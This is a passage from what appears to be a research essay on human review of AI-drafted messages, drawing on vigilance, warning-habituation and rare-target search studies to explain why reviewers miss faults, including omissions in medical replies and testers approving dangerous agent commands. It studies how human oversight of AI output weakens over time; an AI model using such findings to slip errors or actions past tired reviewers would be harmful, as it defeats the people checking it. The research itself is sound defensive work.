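Some of the differences were systematic. The table gives the share of replies containing each kind of content for clinicians, models with minimal instructions, and models that Seegmiller and colleagues had trained to write more like clinicians.

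| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models with minimal instructions | Specially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

With minimal instructions, the models gave explanations and recommendations where clinicians often asked questions. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. The trained models' results show that developers can close much of this gap. Until they do, the reviewer has to notice when a draft is missing a question.

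### Why a missing sentence is hard to catch

Messages are easier to read than commands, but a message can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the dangerous command was visible on the screen.

Suppose a patient tells a clinic that they have been shivering since last night and have a temperature of 38.4°C, and asks whether to take paracetamol and stay in bed. An AI model drafts this reply: "I'm sorry you're feeling so unwell. Fever and chills often come with a viral infection and usually settle in a few days. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and take paracetamol as directed on the packet. Please message us if you're no better by Friday."

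The patient's record shows that they had chemotherapy nine days ago, which they did not think to mention. Chemotherapy can leave people with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, so a fever at this point is an emergency. The reply should have told the patient to go to hospital immediately.

Each sentence of the draft would suit most adults with a fever, so a reviewer who checks it line by line finds nothing to correct. The last line looks like the safety advice, which makes the omission harder to see. The reviewer might shorten the second sentence and soften the greeting, and the log would then show the draft as edited, even though the omission remained. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to know about the chemotherapy and work out what they would tell this patient, instead of asking whether the draft sounds right.

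Writing a reply from scratch prompts people to check for omissions. One eye doctor in Sharma's study described always thinking "Am I forgetting something?" when doing so. With drafts, the doctors described scanning long answers for problems, and their direct edits included 39 deletions but only 14 additions. The small number of additions is consistent with people overlooking omissions, but the drafts may have had few omissions, since other doctors rated the resulting answers as more complete than those written without drafts.

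Evidence from clinical notes is similar. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People can evidently be good at checking drafts, but the review adds that they may find omissions especially hard to spot because there is no wrong sentence to correct.

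Fluent writing probably makes errors in drafts harder to notice. A muddled paragraph from a colleague gives the reader a reason to look again, but a language model can write wrong advice as smoothly as right advice. In Chen's study, most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it, and errors of medical knowledge were less common. The effect of fluency is still a reasonable guess, because neither Chen nor Sharma compared polished and clumsy drafts containing the same error.

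A draft often doesn't contain the facts a reviewer needs to spot its faults. When a Colorado patient wrote about a thin, yellowish discharge from one nostril, the model's draft said the cause might be a leak of the fluid around the brain and advised an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues comment that this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant in this one. The model had no information about the clinic's specialty, but the staff knew it, so they could easily judge the draft. Checking takes more work when the reviewer has to look up the missing fact, as a workshop owner who can't remember last month's quote must.

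Looking things up helps only if the source the reviewer checks is complete. Some record systems now offer an AI-written summary of the patient's chart. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians about such summaries. When the physicians found a summary inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. If the summary also leaves out the chemotherapy, a conscientious reviewer could check the draft against it and approve the reply with more confidence than before.

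### Whether checking declines over weeks

Neither Hu and colleagues' review nor the 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in Guo and colleagues' review measured what share of errors in messages the same reviewers caught as weeks passed. Researchers have mostly recorded how often people use drafts, how much they edit them, how long replies take and what clinicians think of the tool. A clinician who edits less in the third month may be reading less or may be receiving better drafts, and the same two explanations are possible for the GitHub reviewers whose comments dwindled.

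Such a study would also need a standard for what counts as a faulty message, which is harder to settle than whether a command deletes a database. In the Nigerian study, the clinicians who rated the replies agreed less about safety than about the other qualities they judged, with kappas of 0.44 to 0.50. One expert would therefore record a missed fault in some replies that another would consider sound.

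*I Added a Human Veto to My PM Agent* is a developer's post about an agent that drafts status updates for a team's Slack channel. The developer, Kondratiuk, recalls reading every draft carefully in the first week and rubber-stamping them by the third. This is an anecdote, and it is the only week-by-week account here.

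## How attention falls over long watches and repeated prompts

No week-by-week catch rates are available for messages, so the best evidence about declining attention comes from people who watched displays or answered computer warnings. The display experiments mostly concern the vigilance decrement, and the warning experiments concern habituation.

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more submarines as a watch went on, even though they were extensively trained and clearly wanted to find them. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in an experiment published in 1948.

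Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so roughly one movement in 100 to 150 was a skip. Anyone looking at the right moment could see it, but the pointer moved again a second later.

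Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch. Three curves from early laboratories show a similar pattern in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review by Klein and Feltmate. People detected between 67% and 85% of the signals at the start and between just over 50% and 75% at the end. Losses of this size matter a great deal on a submarine patrol, but they can't explain why Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

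Mackworth also varied the conditions of the watch. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. Participants who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message did worse overall, but improved sharply when the message came after an hour and told them to try harder. Giving others a second display that showed an aircraft due to enter a danger zone, and warning them to expect more signals there, made no difference.

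Klein and Feltmate add that feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone message also urged people on, so its benefit may have come from the interruption. An agent maker's standing advice to review every draft carefully resembles the briefing about the danger zone more than the telephone message.

In later studies, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. So the decline that Mackworth measured probably doesn't explain why an owner who sleeps before each working day would read drafts less carefully in December than in September.

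### Worse judgement, more caution or an absent mind

Watchers may miss more signals because their sensitivity has fallen or because their criterion has risen. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that the criterion nearly always rose and that sensitivity fell only under special conditions. According to Parasuraman, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and watchers had to compare each one with a remembered standard. For example, a listener has to remember the usual tone to notice one that is slightly louder, but can hear whether a burst of noise contains a tone without remembering earlier bursts.

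In 1995, See and colleagues challenged this view with a meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies. For each condition, they took the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by a measure of random variation. Klein and Feltmate report that the average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Most conditions showed some loss, so See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in far more kinds of task than Parasuraman's rule allowed.

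The size of the loss depended on the task. When people judged symbols, such as digits, without remembering a standard, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest rates and about 0.5 at the fastest. When they compared a sound or a light with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero to about 1.0. But when they compared symbols with a remembered standard, a slower rate did not reduce the loss.

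Drafts consist of symbols, and they arrive far more slowly than the 5 to 60 events a minute in this analysis. If the workshop owner can see the old quote beside the new draft, their ability to spot a wrong price should decline little over time. If they have to remember the quote, the slow pace may not help. Applying findings about digits on a screen to business letters is a large extrapolation, but it gives another reason to put the source next to the draft.

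Some of the sensitivity loss in See's meta-analysis may also be a measurement artifact. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues pointed out that people in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further, so a rise in the criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a watcher remains equally able to tell signals from noise, with a true *d'* of 3.0, while the criterion *c* rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Detections fall from 69% to 50%, and the true false alarm rate falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. With only 100 harmless items in each period, the watcher will often raise no false alarms in either. If the researcher replaces each zero with half a false alarm to make the calculation possible, the estimated *d'* drops from 3.1 to 2.6.

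Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged creatures. Some participants also saw words for other creatures, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared the targets only with these other creature words, the criterion still rose but sensitivity no longer fell. Other researchers replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence, and Klein and Feltmate agree with this criticism.

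McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found a better way to separate the possibilities. They gave 99 young adults signals of varying strength, then compared how often people reported each strength in the first and last parts of the watch. The curve of reports against signal strength changed in three ways. It shifted towards stronger signals, as it does when people want more evidence before reporting one. It became flatter, as it does when they discriminate less well. It also levelled off below 100%, as it does when their attention sometimes lapses and they miss even the strongest signals.

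Later studies support the higher criterion and the lapses of attention more consistently than the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to data from 553 people and found lapses where an earlier analysis had found falling sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result in a preregistered replication. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which people judge every item, as a reviewer must, and again found that the criterion shifted.

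A reviewer with a higher criterion for flagging errors lets doubtful sentences through but should still stop a glaring mistake. A reviewer whose attention lapses will miss some glaring mistakes too, like the hypothetical reviewer who approves three of every eight drafts without reading them. An investigator could distinguish the two by planting errors that range from subtle to glaring.

### Why attention falls

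People who do tedious monitoring tasks report a heavy mental workload (Grier, 2003), contrary to psychologists' earlier view that their attention drifts because the work demands too little. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. If so, an owner who reads each draft carefully should tire sooner than one who skims, especially when checking means remembering earlier prices and promises. Rest should help, but urging the owner to concentrate should help only a little.

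Another explanation is that the work doesn't hold the watcher's attention, so their mind wanders. If so, a reviewer's misses should come in runs, include obvious faults, and be most common when the drafts are routine. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) reports results that support a role for mind-wandering. Poor performance could also cause mind-wandering, since people who notice that they are doing badly may give up and let their thoughts drift.

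A third group of theories explains the decline by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could do with their attention. As a watch goes on and little happens, the alternatives look better, so the person puts in less effort even though no mental resource has run out. If these theories are right, the owner will check drafts less carefully when customers are waiting than on a quiet afternoon, and more carefully as soon as there is a new reason to care.

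This explanation fits the effect of Mackworth's telephone message better than simple depletion does, because performance jumped without any rest. It also fits the effect of feedback better. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which the standardised fall in sensitivity was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. But feedback did not eliminate the decline, and telling people to expect more signals in the danger zone did not help at all, which is hard for a theory about incentives to explain. Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly right and that how much each contributes depends on the task.

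Part of the change may also come from ordinary learning. Craig proposed that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn the true rate, and found support for this in 30 published studies. An owner who distrusts a new agent might likewise object too often at first, then less often as they learn how often its drafts are wrong.

It matters to the owner which explanation is right, because a lunch break should get a depleted reviewer reading well again, but a reviewer who has decided that other work is more valuable will keep skimming afterward.

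### Does the decline occur in real work?

The radar operators began missing submarines on real patrols, so the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, though simple laboratory tasks may exaggerate it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, although they were far from catching every signal. But Jerison had people watch three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal. The chapter calls the effect of complexity perplexing.

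Researchers have also made their tasks less like real work so that they can measure performance more accurately. As Klein and Feltmate explain, a good estimate of sensitivity needs plenty of false alarms, or a confidence rating after each response. Real lookouts raise few false alarms and give no ratings. A task that produces better estimates may therefore leave out part of what makes watching difficult.

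An office reviewer could easily resemble Adams's participants, doing varied work and missing many faults at a fairly steady rate.

### Habituation to a repeated prompt

People can stop noticing a prompt while wide awake. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation as an unconscious comparison by the brain. The first time people see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When a later warning matches the model, they rely on it and look less closely. A warning that looks different attracts attention again, and the model fades if the warning doesn't appear for a while. Tiredness should also dull responses to new things, whereas habituation affects responses to familiar things most.

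Attention to repeated prompts can fall quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically when people saw a warning for only the second time.

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people at the same time each day for a working week. Each day, the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed in appearance, for example by gaining a red background or wobbling. Every warning appeared four times a day, and participants rated how serious it was. The researchers included pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to help distinguish habituation from fatigue.

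People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. Nobody in the scanner had to decide anything, so the experiment could not show whether people who look less also make worse decisions.

Vance and colleagues' second experiment measured decisions. Students installed and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks on their own Android phones, using an app store the researchers secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they risked losing course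 credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The permission screen always looked the same for 55 of the students and changed its appearance each time for the other 47. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students who saw the unchanging screen refused 55%, and those who saw the changing one refused 76%.

The studies of AI drafts lack a measure like this one, which tracks the same people's catch rate over several weeks. Thesudents' catch rate fell even though they saw only about five permission screens a day, or 71 in all. They also still knew which permissions were dangerous. At the end of the experiment, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones.

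Students were randomly assigned to the changing or unchanging screens, so the difference between 55% and 76% is good evidence that a familiar appearance makes people less careful. The changing screen prevented 21 of the 32 points lost with the unchanging one. The other 11 may have a different cause, such as students getting bored with the study or noticing that nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues analysed only the screens with risky permissions, so their results don't show whether students also became less likely to refuse safe apps.

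A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse a risky app, but the estimate was imprecise and only just passed the researchers' test for a real effect. Rest probably reduces both habituation and tiredness, so if a reviewer recovers after a weekend, we can't tell which of the two they had.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

Warnings can still work after people have seen many of them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing. Some warned of sites that spread malicious software or imitated real sites to steal passwords. Others, known as SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

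| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Password theft | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six kinds of warning, users in this study obeyed most of the warnings they saw, although laboratory studies had led many security experts to expect them to ignore nearly all. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, where users also showed the clearest signs of fatigue. The most common error accounted for 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time, half of them within 2.7 seconds. Frequency may explain the difference, but expired certificates may also be more surprising, because they can appear on sites that used to work normally.

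Unlike Chrome's, Firefox's SSL warning had a picture of a policeman and called the site "untrusted". It also took three clicks to get past, while Chrome's took one. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third, and because Chrome's malware warning took more clicks than Firefox's but deterred fewer people. Firefox also remembered the sites a user had accepted, whereas Chrome showed the same warning at every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

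Chrome also completely blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed, which could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference between the browsers. The comparison therefore supports the view that design has an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Vance's experiment is better evidence because only the appearance of the screen differed between the groups.

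Where a warning puts its information also seems to matter. Chrome explained the specific error in the main text of its warning, and users' decisions varied with the error. Firefox put the explanation in a second dialog, where users confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the error was. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. An approval card that hides the full email behind "Details" may have the same problem, although people are probably more interested in their own emails than in certificates.

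### What should carry over to reviewing drafts

Draft review resembles the clock test in some ways and a permission screen in others. The table compares the features most likely to affect attention.

| Feature | Clock test | Permission screen | Draft review |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the item lasts | About a second | Until the user responds | Until the reviewer responds |
| Pace | One movement a second | Set by the user | Set by the reviewer, within the day's workload |
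| Response | Only when a signal appears | Every time | Every time |
| What changes between items | The pointer's position | The permissions, in a familiar layout | The message, in a familiar layout |

An observer who looks away from Mackworth's clock at the wrong moment misses the signal for good, whereas a wrong price in an email draft stays on the screen. In Klein and Feltmate's account of the early research, Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline when signals last. This is a strong reason not to apply the clock test's figures directly to email. But the lasting signals in such experiments are simple. A reviewer can look at $1,420 for a minute without seeing that it is wrong, so the extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check the price.

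Being able to rest between drafts should also protect reviewers. People in vigilance experiments do worse when events come at irregular times, probably because they can't rest between them. An owner who handles two drafts and then goes back to sanding a table gets breaks from reviewing all day. An owner who saves forty drafts for the evening works more like the radar operator, and may read the last ones badly. Even then, the laboratory finding that performance falls over 20 to 35 minutes may not apply, because the people tested could not set their own pace.

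A lapse of attention has different effects in the clock test and in draft review, because sending a draft requires a response. In the clock test, an observer who stops paying attention does nothing and misses the signal. A reviewer who does nothing only delays the email, and has to click "Send" to let a faulty draft through. Theories of vigilance can explain why a reviewer reads a paragraph without taking it in, but they explain less well why the reviewer then approves it. The habit of giving the same answer to a familiar dialog explains the approval better, and so does a shift in the reviewer's criterion towards approval.

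Habituation is therefore the finding most likely to carry over. Different wording in each email may not be enough to make reviewers read it if the layout stays the same. The permissions in Vance's experiment also varied from app to app, and students still grew careless when the layout didn't change. Vance and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

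How much people will habituate to approving emails is harder to predict. A permission screen interrupts something the user wants to do, whereas an email may be what the owner cares about. An email also takes longer to read than a list of permissions, which gives the reviewer more chances to notice a fault but also more reason to skip the text. About a third of the permission screens in Vance's study contained a risky request, which often reminded students why they were checking.

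The falling catch rate in Anthropic's command experiment could be due to tiredness, habituation or both. A researcher could separate the two by changing the look of the permission prompt for half of the testers just before the dangerous command appears. The new design should raise the catch rate if testers had grown used to the prompt, but not if they were only tired.

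## How rare errors lower the catch rate

As an agent improves, its reviewer has fewer faults to find and may also become worse at finding them. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike the decline in Mackworth's clock test, this effect occurs even when the item stays on the screen until the person responds, as an email draft does.

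In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for target objects in pictures somewhat like the X-ray images at an airport checkpoint. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "no" encouraged people to end the next search a little sooner, until they often gave up before they could have found a target.

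### Wanting more evidence and giving up sooner

When targets are rare, people may miss them because they want more evidence before calling something a target, or because they stop looking before they reach one. In the first case, the owner of the furniture workshop would notice an odd price but let it go, and in the second, the owner would approve a reply after reading only its opening lines.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that varying how common targets were changed people's criterion for answering "yes" and the time they took to answer "no", but not their sensitivity or the time they took to answer "yes". In one experiment, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, but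 their "yes" answers did not get faster, which counts against the idea that people just rush whichever answer they give most often.

Eye-tracking evidence supports the early-quitting explanation. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that in many misses of rare targets, the searcher never looked at the target before answering "no". A reviewer who misses a fault this way stopped before reaching the faulty sentence rather than misjudging it.

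The change in criterion is the better established of the two. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity changed by only 0.13, a difference that could easily have been zero. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller. Small studies tended to report the biggest effects, which often means that weaker results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

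### Do people notice the targets they miss?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many misses were slips. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among up to 18 pictures of toys, food, clothes and birds, and to press one key if they found a tool and a different key if they didn't. Half of them could also press a third key to take back their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed.

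| Displays with a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed, first answers | Corrections allowed, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, people who could correct their answers first missed 27% of the tools, but corrections cut that to 10%. Even people without the correction key slowed down just after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often saw the tool but had already pressed "no".

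For the group without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. Putting the group's averages into the signal detection formulas gives a *d'* (sensitivity) of 3.74 at the highest prevalence and 3.73 at the lowest, while *c* (criterion) rises from 0.59 to 1.37. That looks like a pure shift in criterion, but a habit of pressing "no" could produce much the same numbers, so signal detection theory can't distinguish the two on its own.

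Fleck and Mitroff go too far when they say that rarity has no effect on searches people can correct. Even after corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, and a test with ten people could easily fail to confirm a real increase of that size. Wolfe's group tried penalising fast answers, and miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have delayed the start of their search instead of searching for longer. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also lists forced slowing among the remedies that failed. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) cites later work against slips as a general explanation.

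A second look may still help with some faults. *Errors in visual search* reports that people missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, so the same person might well find the target on another try. They missed harder targets more consistently. An owner who notices a wrong name just after clicking "Send" has made the kind of slip that Fleck and Mitroff describe. But a second look won't help an owner who has forgotten last month's quote.

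### Radiologists and airport screeners

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers mattered much in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They cited a study that had found no significant prevalence effect there. Six years later, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a substantial prevalence effect among specialists who read mammograms (breast X-rays).

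Over nine months, researchers slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% of them in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven were found by all six.

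Part of this 18-point gap may come from the setting, because people may look harder when they know they are in a study. Evans and colleagues argue instead that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The radiologists may have read mammograms less accurately in the clinic, as well as being stricter about which ones they flagged. Their false alarm rate fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had only become stricter, and could still tell cancers from healthy cases as well as they did in the laboratory, a catch rate of 70% should have come with a false alarm rate of about 10%. But there were only 50 healthy cases, so the difference between 10% and 20% is about five mammograms.

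Airport screeners also did better when threats were common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which they searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Detection improved in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice could explain some of this, and Caruso and colleagues note that the screeners received feedback only while threats were common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a matching figure for common threats, we can't tell how much rarity contributed.

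A phone game called Airport Scanner provides far more data, though from players rather than professionals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million trials. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may account for part of the difference. A draft reviewer would have the same disadvantage with a kind of error they had seen only once or twice.

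### When people start to see more problems

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range, and later only 6% did. As blue dots became rarer, people began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

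This widening of a category is called prevalence-induced concept change. It also occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to judge consistently. Offering $10 to each of the five most consistent participants reduced the shift but did not remove it.

One of Levari's experiments is closer to draft review because it used written text. Participants played the part of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed studies. After the first 96, clearly unethical proposals became rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have accepted earlier.

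Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, produced both effects with the same dots. As blue dots became rarer, people who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call a dot blue, while people who got no feedback became more willing. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they are saying "blue" and try to compensate, while those with feedback may say "blue" less often because they notice that most of their errors are now false alarms.

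The effect of removing feedback varies with the task. Caruso and colleagues report that in searches for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, people without feedback did not become reliably more willing to report a target when targets were rare, but they didn't become less willing either. Laboratory experiments that give feedback after every item may therefore exaggerate how reluctant people become to report targets in ordinary work.

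The workshop owner's situation mixes the two conditions. If they question a correct price, they discover the false alarm as soon as they look up the quote, but if they approve a wrong price, they may never find out. On Lyu's explanation, this should make the owner more reluctant to object, because false alarms are the errors they learn about. But this is a guess, since Lyu and colleagues say the effects of partial feedback are unknown.

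### Which faults in a message each effect fits

The search experiments apply to faults that are definitely present or absent and that the reviewer has to find, such as a wrong digit, the wrong recipient or a date that clashes with the calendar. Stopping the search early should matter most when the fault is near the end of a long message or when finding it means opening another document.

Levari's experiments apply to faults that are a matter of degree, such as a curt tone, too much detail or a promise that sounds too firm. Once rude drafts become rare, the owner may start rewriting replies that would have seemed friendly in the first week.

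Both changes could happen to one reviewer at once. The owner might adjust the greeting in every third draft and still let the wrong price through. Nobody has tested this combination on email, but the possibility is a reason to measure the catch rate separately for each kind of fault.

### Rare errors in AI output

Recent studies of AI-related work do not fully test the prevalence effect on people who check AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. About a quarter of their judgements concerned planted errors. Even with errors this common, the experts caught only 44% of them, and they objected to 10% of the correct assessments. *EduPanel* did not vary the error rate, so it does not show how much worse the experts would have done if errors were rare.

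*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied prevalence, but its participants were labelling images to train an AI system, not reviewing AI output. They missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence. Combining several people's judgements did not lower the miss rate, because a majority vote can't help much when most of the voters miss the target.

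Rarity may also help explain Anthropic's result with dangerous commands. Each tester saw just one, among what could be dozens of harmless prompts. Testers who expected few dangerous commands could have started with a low catch rate and become even less suspicious with each harmless prompt. The experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from tiredness or habituation, because every tester saw the same number of dangerous commands.

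A reviewer might also check less for a sensible reason, as a model in Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes clear. In this model, longer checking raises the chance of finding a fault, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. Write *q* for the share of drafts that are faulty, *k* for the average number of minutes it takes to find a fault, and *L* for the minutes lost when a fault goes out instead of being repaired. A reviewer who wants to lose as little time as possible overall should then have a catch rate of

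*H* = 1 − *k*/(*qL*),

and should stop checking altogether once *q* falls below *k*/*L*. Suppose that finding a fault takes one minute on average and that missing one costs 200 minutes more than repairing it.

| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Faulty drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 minutes | 95% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.7 minutes | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | None | 0% | 3 |

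When the agent improves from 100 faults to 10, this reviewer saves more than two minutes per draft but sends out just as many faulty messages. The catch rate can therefore fall without a failure of attention, since checking every draft for three minutes would now take more time than it saved.

The calculation depends on knowing how often the agent is wrong. If 100 drafts in 1,000 are faulty but the reviewer believes only 10 are, they will check for 0.7 minutes and send out 50 faulty messages instead of 5. Lijo tested a similar mistake on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs, each containing nine figures. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the rate was correct. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it is weak evidence about what the workshop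 owner would do.

### A worse reviewer can still send fewer faulty messages

Suppose that an agent's faults fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 drafts, while its reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. The number of faulty messages sent is the number of faulty drafts multiplied by the share that the reviewer misses:

Before: 100 × (1 − 0.90) = 10

After: 10 × (1 − 0.60) = 4

Even if the reviewer had stopped reading, only 10 errors would have gone out, the same number as before. The 2005 search experiment had a similar result. People missed about 35 targets per 1,000 pictures when half of the pictures had targets, and about 3 per 1,000 when 1% did.

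For this reason, a fall in the catch rate is not always a disaster. But the number of faulty messages sent can still rise if the owner gives the improved agent more work. At five times the volume, the agent would produce 50 faulty drafts for every 10 it produced before, and the reviewer would let 20 of the 50 through.

The count is also misleading when the remaining faults are the most harmful. Suppose 95 of the original 100 faults were minor and cost $10 each if sent, while five were serious and cost $1,000 each. The improved agent avoids 90 of the minor faults but none of the serious ones, which leaves five of each. In the last row of the table, the serious faults are also harder to spot, so the reviewer catches 25% of them and 95% of the minor ones, which is still 60% overall.

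| Situation | Minor faults sent | Serious faults sent | Total sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 90% of both kinds caught | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | $595 |
| After, 60% of both kinds caught | 2 | 2 | 4 | $2,020 |
| After, serious faults harder to spot | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4 | About $3,750 |

The number of faulty messages falls by 60%, from 10 to 4, but the total cost more than triples, and in the last row it rises more than sixfold. With that drop in faulty messages, the total cost rises whenever the average fault that gets through becomes more than 2.5 times as expensive.

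It is unclear how often agents improve in this lopsided way. Developers have good reason to fix the most dangerous mistakes first. But a model that writes more fluently still can't give the right price if nobody has shown it the old quote, so some serious errors may remain long after the clumsy sentences are fixed.

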